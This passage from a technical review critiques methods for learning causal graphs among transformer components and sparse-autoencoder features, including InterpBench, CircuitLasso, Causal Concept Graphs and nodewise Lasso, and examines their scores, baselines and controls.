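7. Train the SAE again with a different limit on active features, and be suspicious of arrows that disappear. To check for absorption, compare a feature with a linear probe, a direction trained to detect a known property, as *SAEBench* does for first letters.

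## Tests on networks whose circuits are known

Nobody knows a language model's graph for certain, so researchers also test on networks that they have trained to contain a circuit chosen beforehand. They can then score a learned graph edge by edge, as they do on simulated data, but with features from a neural network.

### Training a network around a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built the 86 small transformers in *InterpBench* this way. All but one began as a short program, such as one that checks whether each token has an odd or even number of letters. A compiler called Tracr can turn such a program into a transformer that follows it exactly. But most of the compiled transformer's weights and activations are zero, so a method could succeed on it and still fail on trained networks. Gupta and colleagues therefore used it only as a template for training a more ordinary transformer.

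To train a network with a known circuit, researchers match each attention head or MLP block in a template with one in the new network. At each training step, they run both networks on one input, but overwrite a matched pair of components with the values those components have on another input. Training then reduces the difference between the two networks' outputs. This existing procedure, called interchange intervention training, never overwrites the unmatched components, so they can end up affecting the output.

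Suppose the template computes 3x + 2 with a single component. The new network could have a matched component that computes 3x + 2 and two unmatched ones, one adding x and the other subtracting it. Its output would be right, and would stay right whenever training overwrote the matched component. To rule this out, Gupta and colleagues add a term to the loss:

$$\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ M(b;\,V \leftarrow s)\big)$$

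Here $M(b;\,V \leftarrow s)$ is the network's output on input b when an unmatched component V takes the value it has on input s, and $y_b$ is the correct output for b. In the example, running the network on x = 1 while the adding component takes its value for x = 4 changes the output from 5 to 8, so training penalizes this arrangement.

The resulting network resembles an ordinary network much more than the compiled template does. For one task, the KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between its weights and those of a normally trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the template. In the 16 main models, swapping the value of a component outside the circuit changed the output on at most 9% of inputs, and in most models on almost none.

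The remaining network performs indirect object identification (IOI). For example, it should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". The network has six layers with four heads each. Its circuit is a simplified version of one that other researchers found in GPT-2 small. One component finds the repeated name, a second passes this information on, and a third makes every name except the repeated one more likely. In GPT-2 small itself, some heads outside the published circuit have larger effects than some heads inside it, so that circuit is less reliable as ground truth than the smaller network's.

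The trained-in circuits aren't perfect either. When Gupta and colleagues overwrote components with zeros instead of values from other inputs, some components outside the circuit had large effects on the output. In one network, overwriting one of them changed every output. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider overwriting with zeros unreliable.

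### A mask instead of a penalty

Yin and colleagues used InterpBench to test CircuitLasso, their regression method. It minimizes the same two terms as NOTEARS but replaces the acyclicity penalty with a fixed order:

$$\min_W \|X - XW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|_1 \quad \text{subject to } W \text{ following the computation order.}$$

X holds the activations of d neurons at each of L places in the network, such as the outputs of its attention and MLP blocks, so it has L × d columns. For two layers, with the four places in the order attention 1, MLP 1, attention 2, MLP 2, W must have the form

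$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & W_{12} & W_{13} & W_{14} \\ 0 & 0 & W_{23} & W_{24} \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & W_{34} \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each $W_{ij}$ is a d × d matrix of weights from the neurons at place i to those at place j. The blocks on and below the diagonal are fixed at zero. This pattern of zeros, called a mask, prevents cycles whatever values the remaining weights take.

The mask makes the problem convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a graph that is only locally best. The average of two matrices that fit the mask also fits it. Without the mask, averaging A → B and B → A would give a cycle. Yin and colleagues solve the masked problem with FISTA, a gradient method with momentum. After each step, FISTA moves every weight toward zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. The gap to the best possible score shrinks at least as fast as 1/k² after k steps. The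 method doesn't need a penalty that increases toward infinity or a threshold to remove near-cycles.

#### Failed assumptions and the role of scale

Yin and colleagues accept that causal sufficiency, independent noise and linearity hold only approximately in a transformer, so they use the weights to rank dependences, not to measure effects. They also answer Reisach and colleagues' criticism that NOTEARS-style methods may only be sorting variables by variance. CircuitLasso can't do this, they argue, because it never learns an order. This is right about the direction of the arrows, but scale can still affect which arrows survive. If a researcher normalizes the predictors but not the variable they predict, a lone predictor keeps its arrow only when

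$$|\text{correlation}| \times \text{standard deviation of the predicted variable} > \text{a threshold set by } \lambda.$$

With a correlation of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6, the method drops the arrow if the predicted variable has a standard deviation of 1 and keeps it if the standard deviation is 2. Components with larger activations would therefore tend to have more incoming arrows. Yin and colleagues describe normalizing the predictors, so anyone using the method should check whether the results change when the predicted variables are standardized too.

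### Accuracy and speed

Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with two other methods on the 16 main networks and the IOI network. EAP (edge attribution patching) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, and EAP-ig is a version with a more accurate gradient estimate. All methods received the same pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, which EAP and EAP-ig require. CircuitLasso pooled the clean and corrupted prompts and averaged the activations over tokens.

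The table adds a graph with no edges for comparison. This graph's SHD equals the number of true edges, which ranges from 2 to 8 per task and totals 53 across the 16 synthetic tasks.

| Method | Mean SHD, all 17 tasks | Mean SHD, 16 synthetic tasks | Share of true edges missed | False edges per synthetic task | Synthetic tasks better / equal / worse than no edges | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
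| No edges | – | 3.31 | 100% | 0 | – | – |
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 67% | 0.85 | 9 / 3 / 4 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 2.19 | 50% | 0.54 | 13 / 1 / 2 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 2.35 | 57% | 0.44 | 11 / 2 / 3 | 16.3 s |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | 2.06 | not reported | not reported | 13 / 1 / 2 | about 60 s |

Yin and colleagues summarize their result as "efficiency at parity of accuracy". The efficiency is real, since the linear version took a third of the time of EAP-ig. They also derived a condition under which it should need less computation. For texts much shorter than the width of the model, the number of tokens has to exceed

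$$\frac{L(L-1)}{24\,S\,(2+f)\sqrt{\epsilon}},$$

where S is the number of layers, f is the factor by which the MLP blocks widen the activations, and ε is the error the solver may leave. In a 12-layer model with f = 4, recording every attention and MLP output gives L = 24. The condition then requires about 32 tokens for ε = 0.0001 and about 320 for ε = 0.000001. The formula ignores constant factors, so these numbers are rough. The bound also grows with depth if the researcher records every layer.

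The evidence that the linear version matches EAP-ig is reasonable but more limited than the averages suggest. Its mean SHD was the same as EAP-ig's on 12 of the 16 synthetic tasks and higher, meaning worse, on the other four. Yin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and don't claim statistical equivalence. The repeated trials add little information, because on 11 tasks the scores of EAP, EAP-ig and the linear version didn't change across the three trials.

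The IOI task has a large influence on the averages. The per-task results cover only the synthetic tasks, but the means imply an SHD on IOI of about 16 for the linear version, 15.7 for EAP-ig and 12 for EAP. EAP thus had the worst overall average but did best on the task with the largest errors. Without the number of true edges in the IOI network, it is impossible to tell whether any of the three methods beat an empty graph there.

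Matching EAP-ig is a respectable result. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on the 16 main networks, the exact patching method ACDC did best, EAP-ig was statistically indistinguishable from it, and EAP did poorly. They found very small gradients in these networks, possibly because of how they trained them, and suggest this is a reason some gradient-based methods struggled. Beating EAP on InterpBench is therefore a weaker result than beating it on an ordinary network.

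### Many missed edges

Even the better methods improve only modestly on the empty graph. Linear CircuitLasso lowers the mean SHD from 3.31 to 2.35, a reduction of 29%, and EAP-ig lowers it by 34%. CircuitLasso misses an average of 1.90 of the 3.31 true edges per task, or 57%. On three tasks it does worse than the empty graph, although on one of these the scores are close (3.33 against 3). *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends comparisons with null baselines like this one in its guidelines for claims about circuits.

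SHD favors methods that predict few edges when the true graph is small, because even an empty graph has a low SHD. Gupta and colleagues instead used the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a method ranks true edges above false ones. Random ranking scores 0.5 regardless of circuit size, so a method gains nothing by leaving edges out.

CircuitLasso drew about 30 edges over the 16 synthetic tasks, and about 23 of them were correct. All seven false edges in the error breakdown came from two tasks. This supports using CircuitLasso to propose edges for further testing, but a missing edge is weak evidence that two components aren't connected.

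#### Where the errors occur

Nine of the tasks have only two true edges. EAP-ig finds exactly one of them in all nine tasks, while linear CircuitLasso finds one edge in seven tasks and neither edge in the other two. No method finds both edges in any of the nine. In eight of these tasks, every component in the circuit has the same effect when Gupta and colleagues overwrite it with its average, as one would expect if the circuit had just one component. The two edges would then connect the input to that component and that component to the output.

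If so, half of the synthetic tasks don't test whether a method can find connections *between* components. The uniform result also suggests that something in the setup may prevent every method from finding one of the two edges, though Yin and colleagues don't discuss this.

Linear CircuitLasso returned an empty graph on two of the two-edge tasks, one where the network abbreviates each token and one where it alternates the capitalization of each token's letters. The nonlinear version got an SHD of 1 on both, the same as EAP-ig. The linear weights on these tasks may have been nonzero but too small to survive the L1 penalty. The nonlinear version was at least as accurate as the linear one on every synthetic task and more accurate on six. Yin and colleagues describe this improvement as diminishing returns because the nonlinear version took 3.7 times as long, but the extra 44 seconds or so per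 task may be worth it for a researcher who cares about missing edges.

The three tasks on which the linear version did worse than an empty graph all require comparing tokens: detecting whether numbers rise or fall, removing consecutive duplicates, and extracting the unique tokens. Averaging over tokens is a plausible cause, because it discards the information about position that these tasks depend on, but it can't be the whole explanation. EAP-ig, which uses patching rather than regression on averages, did worse than an empty graph on two of the same three tasks. CircuitLasso also did well on other tasks that combine several tokens. For a network that compares how many opening and closing brackets have appeared so far, it found between five and six of the eight edges on average and added no false ones.

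Gupta and colleagues regard their benchmark as a minimum standard. Each network is tiny and performs one task, and they argue that if a method can't recover an accurate circuit from such a network, it won't be reliable on a state-of-the-art language model.

### Are the listed edges the real ones?

An SHD is only as reliable as the list of true edges it is compared against. InterpBench's training procedure swaps whole components, so it controls which components matter but not which connections they use. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that keeping only the listed edges could lose contributions that the benchmark's own evaluation preserves. To reproduce that evaluation exactly, they had to keep every outgoing connection of every component in the circuit. For the largest circuit, this turned 30 listed edges into 587, partly because they also counted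 connections more finely, with separate edges into different parts of an attention head.

None of the ten networks they converted is among the 16 synthetic networks Yin and colleagues used, but both groups were trained with the same method. Some of CircuitLasso's seven "false" edges could therefore be real connections that the list omits, and CircuitLasso's true miss rate could be higher than 57%. Many of the extra connections lead to components that don't affect the output, so a researcher interested only in the task could reasonably leave them out.

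The training procedure may also make false edges unusually easy to avoid. Gupta and colleagues expect it to make the components outside the circuit constant on inputs from the task. A regression can't produce an edge to or from a component that never varies. In a language model, most components vary from sentence to sentence for reasons unrelated to the behavior under study, and many vary together, so CircuitLasso's low rate of false edges may not carry over.

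### Nobody had to find the direction

The mask allows each edge in only one direction, so CircuitLasso can't reverse an edge, and its SHD is the number of missed edges plus the number of false ones. Any learner given the same mask would get every direction right, even if it chose its edges at random.

The results are therefore evidence about whether sparse regression can select edges from recordings. They don't show that an acyclicity penalty could find the order of the layers, because CircuitLasso never uses one. Omitting the penalty is sensible for a tool, since the order is already known. But it would be a mistake to cite CircuitLasso as a success for NOTEARS on neural networks, even though the two share an objective.

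#### A proposal to run NOTEARS itself

Mechanistic Validity's *C09 — NOTEARS DAG Discovery* proposes running NOTEARS on attention heads and MLP layers without the layer order and computing the SHD to a known circuit, which would test this. It would count a match as "observational confirmation" of the circuit's connections, but adds that the edges might be predictive relationships that pass through the residual stream, not direct causal connections.

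Some details would need work before the test could be convincing. The proposal counts an SHD below 5 as recovery of the circuit, but an empty graph would meet that standard on 13 of the 16 synthetic InterpBench tasks. The equation also gives each component one column of data, but an attention head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers, and the documentation gives no method for reducing them to one. Using the length of the output vector, for instance, would give two opposite outputs the same value.

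The proposal includes no results. A companion script for the PC algorithm is only a stub. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small uses ablation, patching and weight analysis, but does not learn a DAG. No one seems to have published a run of NOTEARS on a network with a known circuit. The future research directions in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, include learning the graph of a network's components by sparse regression or Bayesian structure learning.

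GPT-2 small's IOI circuit would also be a difficult first target. According to the Mechanistic Validity case study, researchers relied partly on the order of the layers to infer one of the circuit's main links, which runs from the heads that detect a repeated name to the heads that suppress it. Other researchers have found different sets of heads that reproduce the behavior about equally well. The circuit also contains backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the main ones, and recordings of normal runs may reveal little about these backups. The InterpBench networks avoid most of these problems.

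### The missing comparison

A useful experiment would apply several learners to the same recordings from the same InterpBench networks:

| Learner | Scale of the data | What the run would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with the true layer order as a mask | raw and standardized | how many edges a learner can find if it knows every direction |
| NOTEARS with the same mask | raw and standardized | whether the NOTEARS solver adds errors of its own |
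| NOTEARS without a mask | raw | whether it can recover the order from activations |
| NOTEARS without a mask | standardized | how much of that success depends on scale |
| Sorting by variance, then regression (sortnregress) | raw | how much of the order variance alone reveals |
| Regression with random and reversed orders | standardized | how well a learner scores with uninformative or wrong directions |
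| No edges | – | the score for finding nothing |

With the mask, h is zero for every allowed W, so NOTEARS and the masked regression have the same best solution if they use the same score. Any difference between them would come from the solver or from thresholding. Without the mask, if sortnregress does as well as NOTEARS on raw data, the acyclicity penalty added nothing. It would be more interesting if NOTEARS still beat random orders on standardized data, because something other than scale would then have to carry information about direction.

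λ should be set in the same way for every learner, for example by prediction error on new inputs. It should not be set by SHD, because computing SHD requires the known circuit that the learners are being tested on recovering.

Structural Hamming distance gives a fully reversed chain the same score as an empty graph, so researchers should count missing, false and reversed edges separately. The most direct measure of how well a method learns direction is the share of edges pointing the right way, among those that connect the right pairs of nodes. Guessing the directions at random would give about 50%.

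The 16 synthetic tasks are too small for this measure to be precise. If NOTEARS located as many edges as CircuitLasso did, about 23, guessing would give 50% with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a score of 65% would be weak evidence that it does better than guessing. The ten networks that Geng and colleagues converted list 146 edges in total, which would reduce the standard error to about 4 points if a learner located them all. Even this is optimistic, because edges in the same network aren't independent. A learner that gets the order of two layers wrong will reverse every edge between them.

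## Graphs learned from the features of language models

Researchers who learn a graph from a pretrained language model can't compute a structural Hamming distance (SHD) because they have no known circuit to compare the graph against. Instead, they have defended their graphs with readable examples, new scores and ablations.

The most direct application of a NOTEARS-style method is *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, which Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz published in March 2026. Yin and colleagues used CircuitLasso to link the SAE features of each layer of GPT-2 small to those of the next. Song and colleagues modeled how the features at one token depend on one another and on features at earlier tokens. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, draws edges without arrowheads. An edge means something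 different in each case:

| Work | Variables | Meaning of an edge | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Causal Concept Graphs* | 64 features in one layer, averaged over each question | one feature helps predict another on the same question | learned, with a soft acyclicity penalty |
| Yin and colleagues | 32,768 features in each of 12 layers, averaged over each sentence | a feature helps predict a feature in the next layer | assumed from the layer order |
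| Song and colleagues, between tokens | 3,072 features in one layer | a feature helps predict a feature at a later token | assumed from the order of the text |
| Song and colleagues, within a token | the same features | a feature helps predict another at the same token | restricted by the numbering of the features |
| *Conditional Dependence Structure* | SAE features | two features help predict each other, given the rest | left out |

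### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab and colleagues recorded the residual stream at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. They used 300 questions from each of three datasets: ARC-Challenge (science exams), StrategyQA (questions with unstated reasoning steps) and LogiQA (logic problems). They averaged the activations over each question's tokens to get one list of 1,024 values per question. For each dataset, they trained an SAE with 256 features, exactly 13 of which are active on any question, and kept the 64 features that were active most often.

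They then minimized

$$\|C - CW\|^2 + 0.02\,\|W\|_1 + 0.05\,h(W), \qquad h(W) = \mathrm{tr}(e^{W \circ W}) - 64,$$

where C has one row per question and one column per feature. They call h the DAGMA penalty, but this formula is the matrix exponential from NOTEARS, not DAGMA's log-determinant. The weight on h stays fixed at 0.05, as it would in GOLEM, but without the likelihood score that lets GOLEM work with a soft penalty.

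The learned graphs have 226 edges for ARC-Challenge, 260 for StrategyQA and 234 for LogiQA, or about 6% of all possible edges. The method uses very little data. Each SAE has over 500,000 weights but was trained on only 300 activation vectors, one per question, and it has nearly as many features as there are questions. With 13 active features per question, the 64 features in a graph can each be active on at most 61 questions on average.

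The LogiQA graph may also have been learned from incomplete prompts. In the paper's histogram of prompt lengths, LogiQA prompts have close to zero words, because the dataset keeps its passages in separate fields. If GPT-2 received only these prompts, its activations can't reflect any deduction. Meherab and colleagues nevertheless interpret the graph's chain-like shape as consistent with sequential deduction. Their drawings label features only by number, so readers can't judge whether a given arrow is plausible.

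#### A score computed inside the fitted model

To test the graphs, Meherab and colleagues introduced the Causal Fidelity Score. It compares 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with 20 features chosen at random:

$$\mathrm{CFS} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{s=1}^{20} \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{chosen}}}{\max(\Delta_{\text{random}},\,0.001)},\ 10\right)$$

Δ is the average change in the features that a feature points to when the researcher sets that feature to zero. A score of 1 is meant to represent chance. Over three datasets and five random seeds, the averages were:

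| How the 20 features were chosen | Causal Fidelity Score |
|---|---|
| most outgoing arrows in the learned graph | 5.65 |
| highest variance | 3.38 |
| largest activations | 2.48 |
| at random | 1.03 |

Meherab and colleagues call the variance ranking a "ROME-style" baseline, after ROME, a method for locating and editing facts in a language model. They acknowledge that the baseline omits ROME's tracing procedure, which runs the model on corrupted inputs.

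The main problem is where the zeroing takes place. Nobody overwrites anything in GPT-2. The calculation sets a column of C to zero and multiplies by W again. Zeroing feature i changes the prediction for feature j on question n by $C_{ni}W_{ij}$, and SAE activations are never negative, so

$$\Delta_i = \Big(\sum_n C_{ni}\Big) \times \big(\text{average weight of the arrows out of } i\big).$$

This is the feature's total activation times its average outgoing weight. Calculating it from the fitted W requires no interventions, and its value would be the same even if every arrow were spurious. Features with large activations score higher than random ones because total activation is one of the two factors.

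Meherab and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of wide causal reach, but Δ averages the effects on a feature's targets instead of adding them up. A feature with one arrow of weight 0.4 therefore gets twice the Δ of an equally active feature with ten arrows of weight 0.2, although the second feature changes more in total. The score also leaves out effects that pass through several arrows, and it leaves out negative arrows because the definition includes only weights above 0.01. They chose layer 12 over a later layer partly to leave more room for interventions to have downstream effects, but the score includes nothing downstream of layer 12.

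#### Random features without arrows

A random feature with no outgoing arrows has a Δ of zero. The formula replaces that zero with 0.001, so the ratio usually reaches the cap of 10. Meherab and colleagues report that this happens often and conclude that 5.65 is a lower bound, because the uncapped ratios would be larger.

The cap can also inflate the score. Suppose half of the random features have no outgoing arrows, and all other features, chosen or random, have the same Δ. The ratio is then capped at 10 for half of the pairs and is 1 for the rest, so the score is 5.5. This is close to the published result, even though the chosen features have no more effect than any other feature with outgoing arrows. Meherab and colleagues suggest fixing this by drawing the random features only from those with outgoing arrows.

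They explain the missing arrows by saying that most features in such a sparse graph have no outgoing arrows. But 226 arrows among 64 features average 3.5 per feature, and in a random DAG with that many arrows, only about 14% of features would have no outgoing ones. If most features have none, the arrows must be concentrated in a few hubs, and a score that selects features by their number of arrows would mostly detect those hubs.

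The random baseline is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. In the example where half the features have no arrows, comparing random features with other random features would give a mean of 2.75. The reported baseline is 1.032, with a standard deviation of 0.034, for each of the three datasets. Three different graphs would be unlikely to produce identical figures if the baseline depended on their weights.

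When Meherab and colleagues removed the acyclicity term, the score fell to about 4.2. They conclude that the term helps to recover a plausible causal order. A simpler explanation is that least squares without the penalty keeps arrows in both directions between correlated features, so fewer features have no outgoing arrows. In the example with equal effects, the score drops from 5.65 to 4.2 if the share of random features without outgoing arrows falls from 52% to 36%, even if the accuracy of the arrows doesn't change.

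Having fewer edges doesn't always raise the score. When a stronger L1 penalty reduced the graph to fewer than 50 edges, the score fell toward that of the features with the largest activations. Some of the 20 chosen features may have had no edges in that graph.

#### Room for cycles

The reported values of h, between 0.00051 and 0.00057, are too large to be rounding error at single precision, although Meherab and colleagues describe them as effectively zero at that precision. Single-precision numbers near 64 are about 0.000008 apart, so these values are more than 60 times the rounding step. They are also about 50,000 times the tolerance that NOTEARS uses.

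For a cycle between two features with the same weight w in both directions,

$$h = 2\cosh(w^2) - 2 \approx w^4.$$

Setting this equal to 0.00051 gives w = 0.15. The graph could therefore contain a two-way link with both weights 15 times the edge threshold of 0.01. It could also consist entirely of two-way links, since 113 of them with weights of 0.046 would give the same h.

The reported values neither prove nor rule out cycles in the published graphs. Much of h could come from strong arrows whose reverse weights are just below 0.01, and thresholding would remove those reverse weights. A topological sort, which tries to list the features so that every arrow points forward, would show almost instantly whether a graph has cycles.

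The soft penalty makes leftover cycles likely. At the end of training, 0.05 × h contributes about 0.000025 to an objective whose squared-error term is around 3, so removing the cycles would barely lower the objective.

#### Directions and stated limits

Features from the same layer can't affect each other, so the directions of the links between them would not be meaningful even if every cycle were removed. The method still chooses each direction by least squares, and Meherab and colleagues don't describe standardizing the features, so their variances probably influence many of these choices.

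The researchers list several limits. Transformers are highly nonlinear, reasoning probably spans several layers, and the study tested only one model. They also found a bug in their comparison of SAEs with and without the penalty on covariance between features, so they treat that comparison as qualitative. A classifier used the features to identify the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but they warn that it may have relied on the format of the prompts. They recommend treating the graphs as partial evidence.

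They also describe the graphs as stable across seeds, but they report only how much the score varies, not how many edges reappear when the seed changes. The number of recurring edges would be more useful, because a dictionary trained on 300 examples may well learn different features each time.

### From layer to layer in GPT-2 small

Yin and colleagues avoid most of these problems by linking features in different layers. They use 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a collection of examples from linguistics publications, each marked as acceptable or unacceptable. They fit regressions to predict each layer's features from those of the previous layer, and a final regression to predict the acceptability label from the features of layer 12.

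To draw a circuit, they start from the layer-12 features with the largest weights in the final regression and trace the strongest links backward. They name each feature by looking at the tokens that activate it and by changing words in a sentence to see whether the activation changes as expected. For a circuit that explains a single sentence, they multiply each weight by the feature's activation on that sentence.

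The published circuit covers five layers and contains several kinds of links:

- **Persistence.** A feature for words ending in "-self" has a counterpart in every layer from 8 to 12.
- **Merging and narrowing.** One layer-9 feature combines the meanings of two layer-8 features, while a layer-11 feature keeps only "himself" from a broader "-self" feature in layer 10.
- **Links between related concepts.** A layer-9 feature for hunger and thirst leads to a layer-10 feature for "ate" and "eat".
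- **Spurious links.** A layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst leads to the "-self" feature in layer 12.

The persistent links are the most credible and the least surprising, because the residual stream carries a feature forward unless something changes it. They are most useful for checking that the regression can find connections that almost certainly exist.

Yin and colleagues say the link from hunger to "-self" comes from words that often occur in the same sentences. Averaging over tokens makes this kind of error likely. If two features are active at opposite ends of a sentence, their averages still rise together, and the regression doesn't show whether any attention head connected them.

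They also find a link from eating in layer 8 to hunger in layer 9 and call it anti-causal, since people usually get hungry before they eat. This confuses causes in the world with causes inside the network. The arrow concerns GPT-2's features, and a network can use a word about eating as evidence that a sentence is about hunger. For the same reason, the fact that hunger makes people eat is no evidence for the arrow from hunger to "eat".

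Yin and colleagues chose the features in the drawing because people can interpret them, and they present the study as qualitative. It shows that some paths among the learned weights can be interpreted, but it does not measure what share of the weights can be.

#### Ablation checks

They also tested the circuits with two measures from Marks and colleagues. Faithfulness is the share of performance that remains after removing everything outside the circuit, and should be close to 1. Completeness is the share that remains after removing the circuit itself, and should be close to 0. When they removed features, their circuits did about as well as those from SHIFT, Marks and colleagues' patching-based method. They then removed individual edges, which SHIFT doesn't support, and found that a small set of edges accounted for most of the predictions.

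This is better evidence than a score computed from the graph's own weights, because the circuit has to preserve predictions of something outside the graph. But Yin and colleagues learned and tested the circuits on the same sentences. The target is also a label that linguists assigned, so the last arrows in the circuit show which features predict a human judgment, not what makes GPT-2 produce a particular next word.

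A further experiment tested whether regression can find useful features. The task was to predict people's professions from short biographies, using training data in which profession and gender were linked. Yin and colleagues ranked the SAE features by their regression weights, picked out the gender-related ones by hand, set them to zero and retrained the classifier. They then measured accuracy on test data in which profession and gender were independent:

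| Model | No correction | SHIFT, retrained | CircuitLasso, retrained | Runtime of SHIFT and CircuitLasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 61.9% | 93.1% | 94.2% | 356 s and 62 s |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.6% | 94.2% | 95.1% | 477 s and 73 s |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.8% | 96.0% | 96.9% | 1,056 s and 125 s |

The runtimes exclude the time people spent interpreting features. Regression on recordings selected features at least as useful as those found by patching, in about a fifth of the time or less. It used features from a single layer, so the result supports the weights between features and the label but doesn't test any arrow between two features. Yin and colleagues don't present it as a test of such arrows.

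### Arrows between and within tokens

Song and colleagues learn the features and the arrows together rather than starting from a trained SAE. They trained their model on activations from Pythia-160M for 50 million tokens. The loss combines the activations' reconstruction error, an L1 penalty on all arrows, and the absolute size of whatever the arrows leave unexplained. Arrows can span up to 20 tokens, and for each pair of features, Song and colleagues report the strongest weight across these distances.

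The strongest arrows between tokens follow familiar patterns in text. Nationality adjectives such as "Japanese" lead to the nouns they describe (weight 0.81), and words such as "senate" lead to formal verbs such as "deny" (weight 0.99). In court documents, a feature for "appeals" leads to one for "affirmed". When Song and colleagues allowed gaps of up to 100 tokens, they also found a link from "seek" to "opportunity".

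All of these arrows point forward in the text, but each connects two features in the same layer, so none of them can be an effect inside the model while it reads a fixed text. Someone could find the link between "appeals" and "affirmed" by counting words in court documents, without a neural network. Song and colleagues also observe that strongly linked features tend to be active on very similar prompts. A shared cause, such as the genre of the text, would produce the same pattern.

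They tested the method on legal documents, XML files and emails, each with a known pattern of this kind. Their measure was the weight of the expected arrow divided by the standard deviation of all the weights. They compared it with ordinary regression on standard SAE features:

| Text | SAE and regression | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Legal documents | 0.54 | 19.95 |
| XML files | 0.94 | 8.63 |
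| Emails | 0.74 | 2.66 |

The method clearly makes these patterns stand out, but part of the gap may come from sparsity, because an L1 penalty that sets most weights to zero also shrinks the standard deviation in the denominator. The test also can't show whether Pythia uses the known pattern, because that pattern is in the text itself.

Another difficulty is that a node can have several meanings. Depending on the example, feature 2592 represents a court's location, "decision" and "observance", "research", "magazine" or "module", so an arrow into or out of it doesn't link two definite concepts.

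#### How the same-token arrows get their direction

Song and colleagues require the matrix M for arrows within a token to be strictly lower triangular. In their equations, a feature can then influence only features with higher numbers, which rules out cycles as CircuitLasso's mask does.

All eight same-token arrows that they list run from a higher-numbered feature to a lower-numbered one, for example from feature 1582 (a month) to feature 363 (a full date). Their arrows between tokens run in both numerical directions. Unless they renumbered the features, they seem to have read the matrix the opposite way from the equations when they listed the arrows, and each arrow should be reversed.

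Training decides which concept gets which number, so the numbering need not be arbitrary and could, in principle, give causes lower numbers than their effects. Whether it does depends on whether the data uniquely determine the features and arrows.

Song and colleagues claimed this in one version of their paper, based on an existing theorem about nonlinear models. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they show that the theorem can't apply to their linear model. With n features, the theorem requires n independent equations plus one for each pair of features linked at the same token. A linear model gives at most n, so the theorem doesn't apply if even one pair is linked at the same token.

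They replaced it with a weaker theorem, which leaves the features undetermined up to an invertible mixing of them. A small example shows how much freedom this allows. Let feature a influence feature b at the same token:

$$a_t = 0.5\,a_{t-1} + \epsilon_t, \qquad b_t = 0.4\,a_t + 0.5\,b_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

Now define a new feature, $b'_t = b_t - 0.4\,a_t$. Substituting gives

$$b'_t = 0.2\,a_{t-1} + 0.5\,b'_{t-1} + \eta_t.$$

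An arrow from the previous token has replaced the same-token arrow. If the direction in activation space that represents a changes to compensate, the same noise produces exactly the same activations in both models. The L1 penalty is lower for the version without the same-token arrow, because its weights add up to 1.2 instead of 1.4. The same substitution can set every entry of any matrix M to zero.

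Song and colleagues add a corollary that is meant to rule out such mixing. It requires every feature with outgoing same-token arrows to point to at least one feature that no other feature points to, and it requires the estimation method to favor a sparse M. The example meets the first condition, since only a points to b. But the proof assumes that mixing features can only add entries to M, and in the example mixing removes the only entry. The corollary doesn't appear to hold as stated. Song and colleagues also limit how many features can be active at once, which might favor one version over the other, but their theorem doesn't cover that step.

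The simulations can't settle the matter either, because the true graph in them already satisfies the restriction on M. Each same-token arrow runs from one feature to the next in the numbering. The method recovered the arrows accurately with three features, and in tests with up to 1,024 features, the features it found correlated at about 0.9 with the true ones.

### Graphs without arrowheads

An undirected graph of a single layer is easier to defend than a directed one. Researchers can learn one with nodewise Lasso, the method of *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006). It predicts each variable from all the others with an L1 penalty and connects that variable to those with nonzero weights. For Gaussian data, an edge means that two variables remain dependent once all the others are known. The paper proves that the method finds the correct graph as the sample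 grows, if the graph is sparse enough and certain other conditions hold.

An undirected edge can connect two variables even when neither causes the other. Suppose B = A + C + e, where A, C and e are independent and each have variance 1. Predicting A from the other two variables gives B a weight of 0.5 and C a weight of −0.5. The graph therefore connects A and C, although their only relation is that both cause B, which is a collider. A shared cause in an earlier layer also leaves an edge between the variables it affects.

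*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* applies nodewise Lasso to GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. It first narrows the candidate pairs, then runs the regressions on many samples and compares the results with a null model. The graphs, which come from ordinary web text and a collection of biology texts, are sparse and stable under resampling, and many neighborhoods link features with related meanings. The web and biology graphs share only part of their structure. Neither the raw correlations between features nor the similarity of their directions explains the graphs well.

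A forum post, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, describes a very similar procedure in more detail, for an SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B. For each feature, the procedure keeps the candidates most strongly correlated with it and runs the Lasso on them. It keeps an edge between two features only if the Lasso for each selects the other. It repeats this on 30 samples, each with a control that shuffles every feature's values separately.

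| Edge appears in at least | Edges found | Edges expected from shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| 2 samples | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 3 samples | 31,429 | 110 |
| 10 samples | 5,286 | 0 |
| 30 samples | 302 | 0 |

A single run would have been almost worthless, because shuffled data produced 96% as many edges as the real data. Requiring an edge to appear twice reduced the expected share of false edges to about 3.5%. *Causal Concept Graphs* has no comparable control, although shuffling the 64 columns of C and learning the graph again would be easy.

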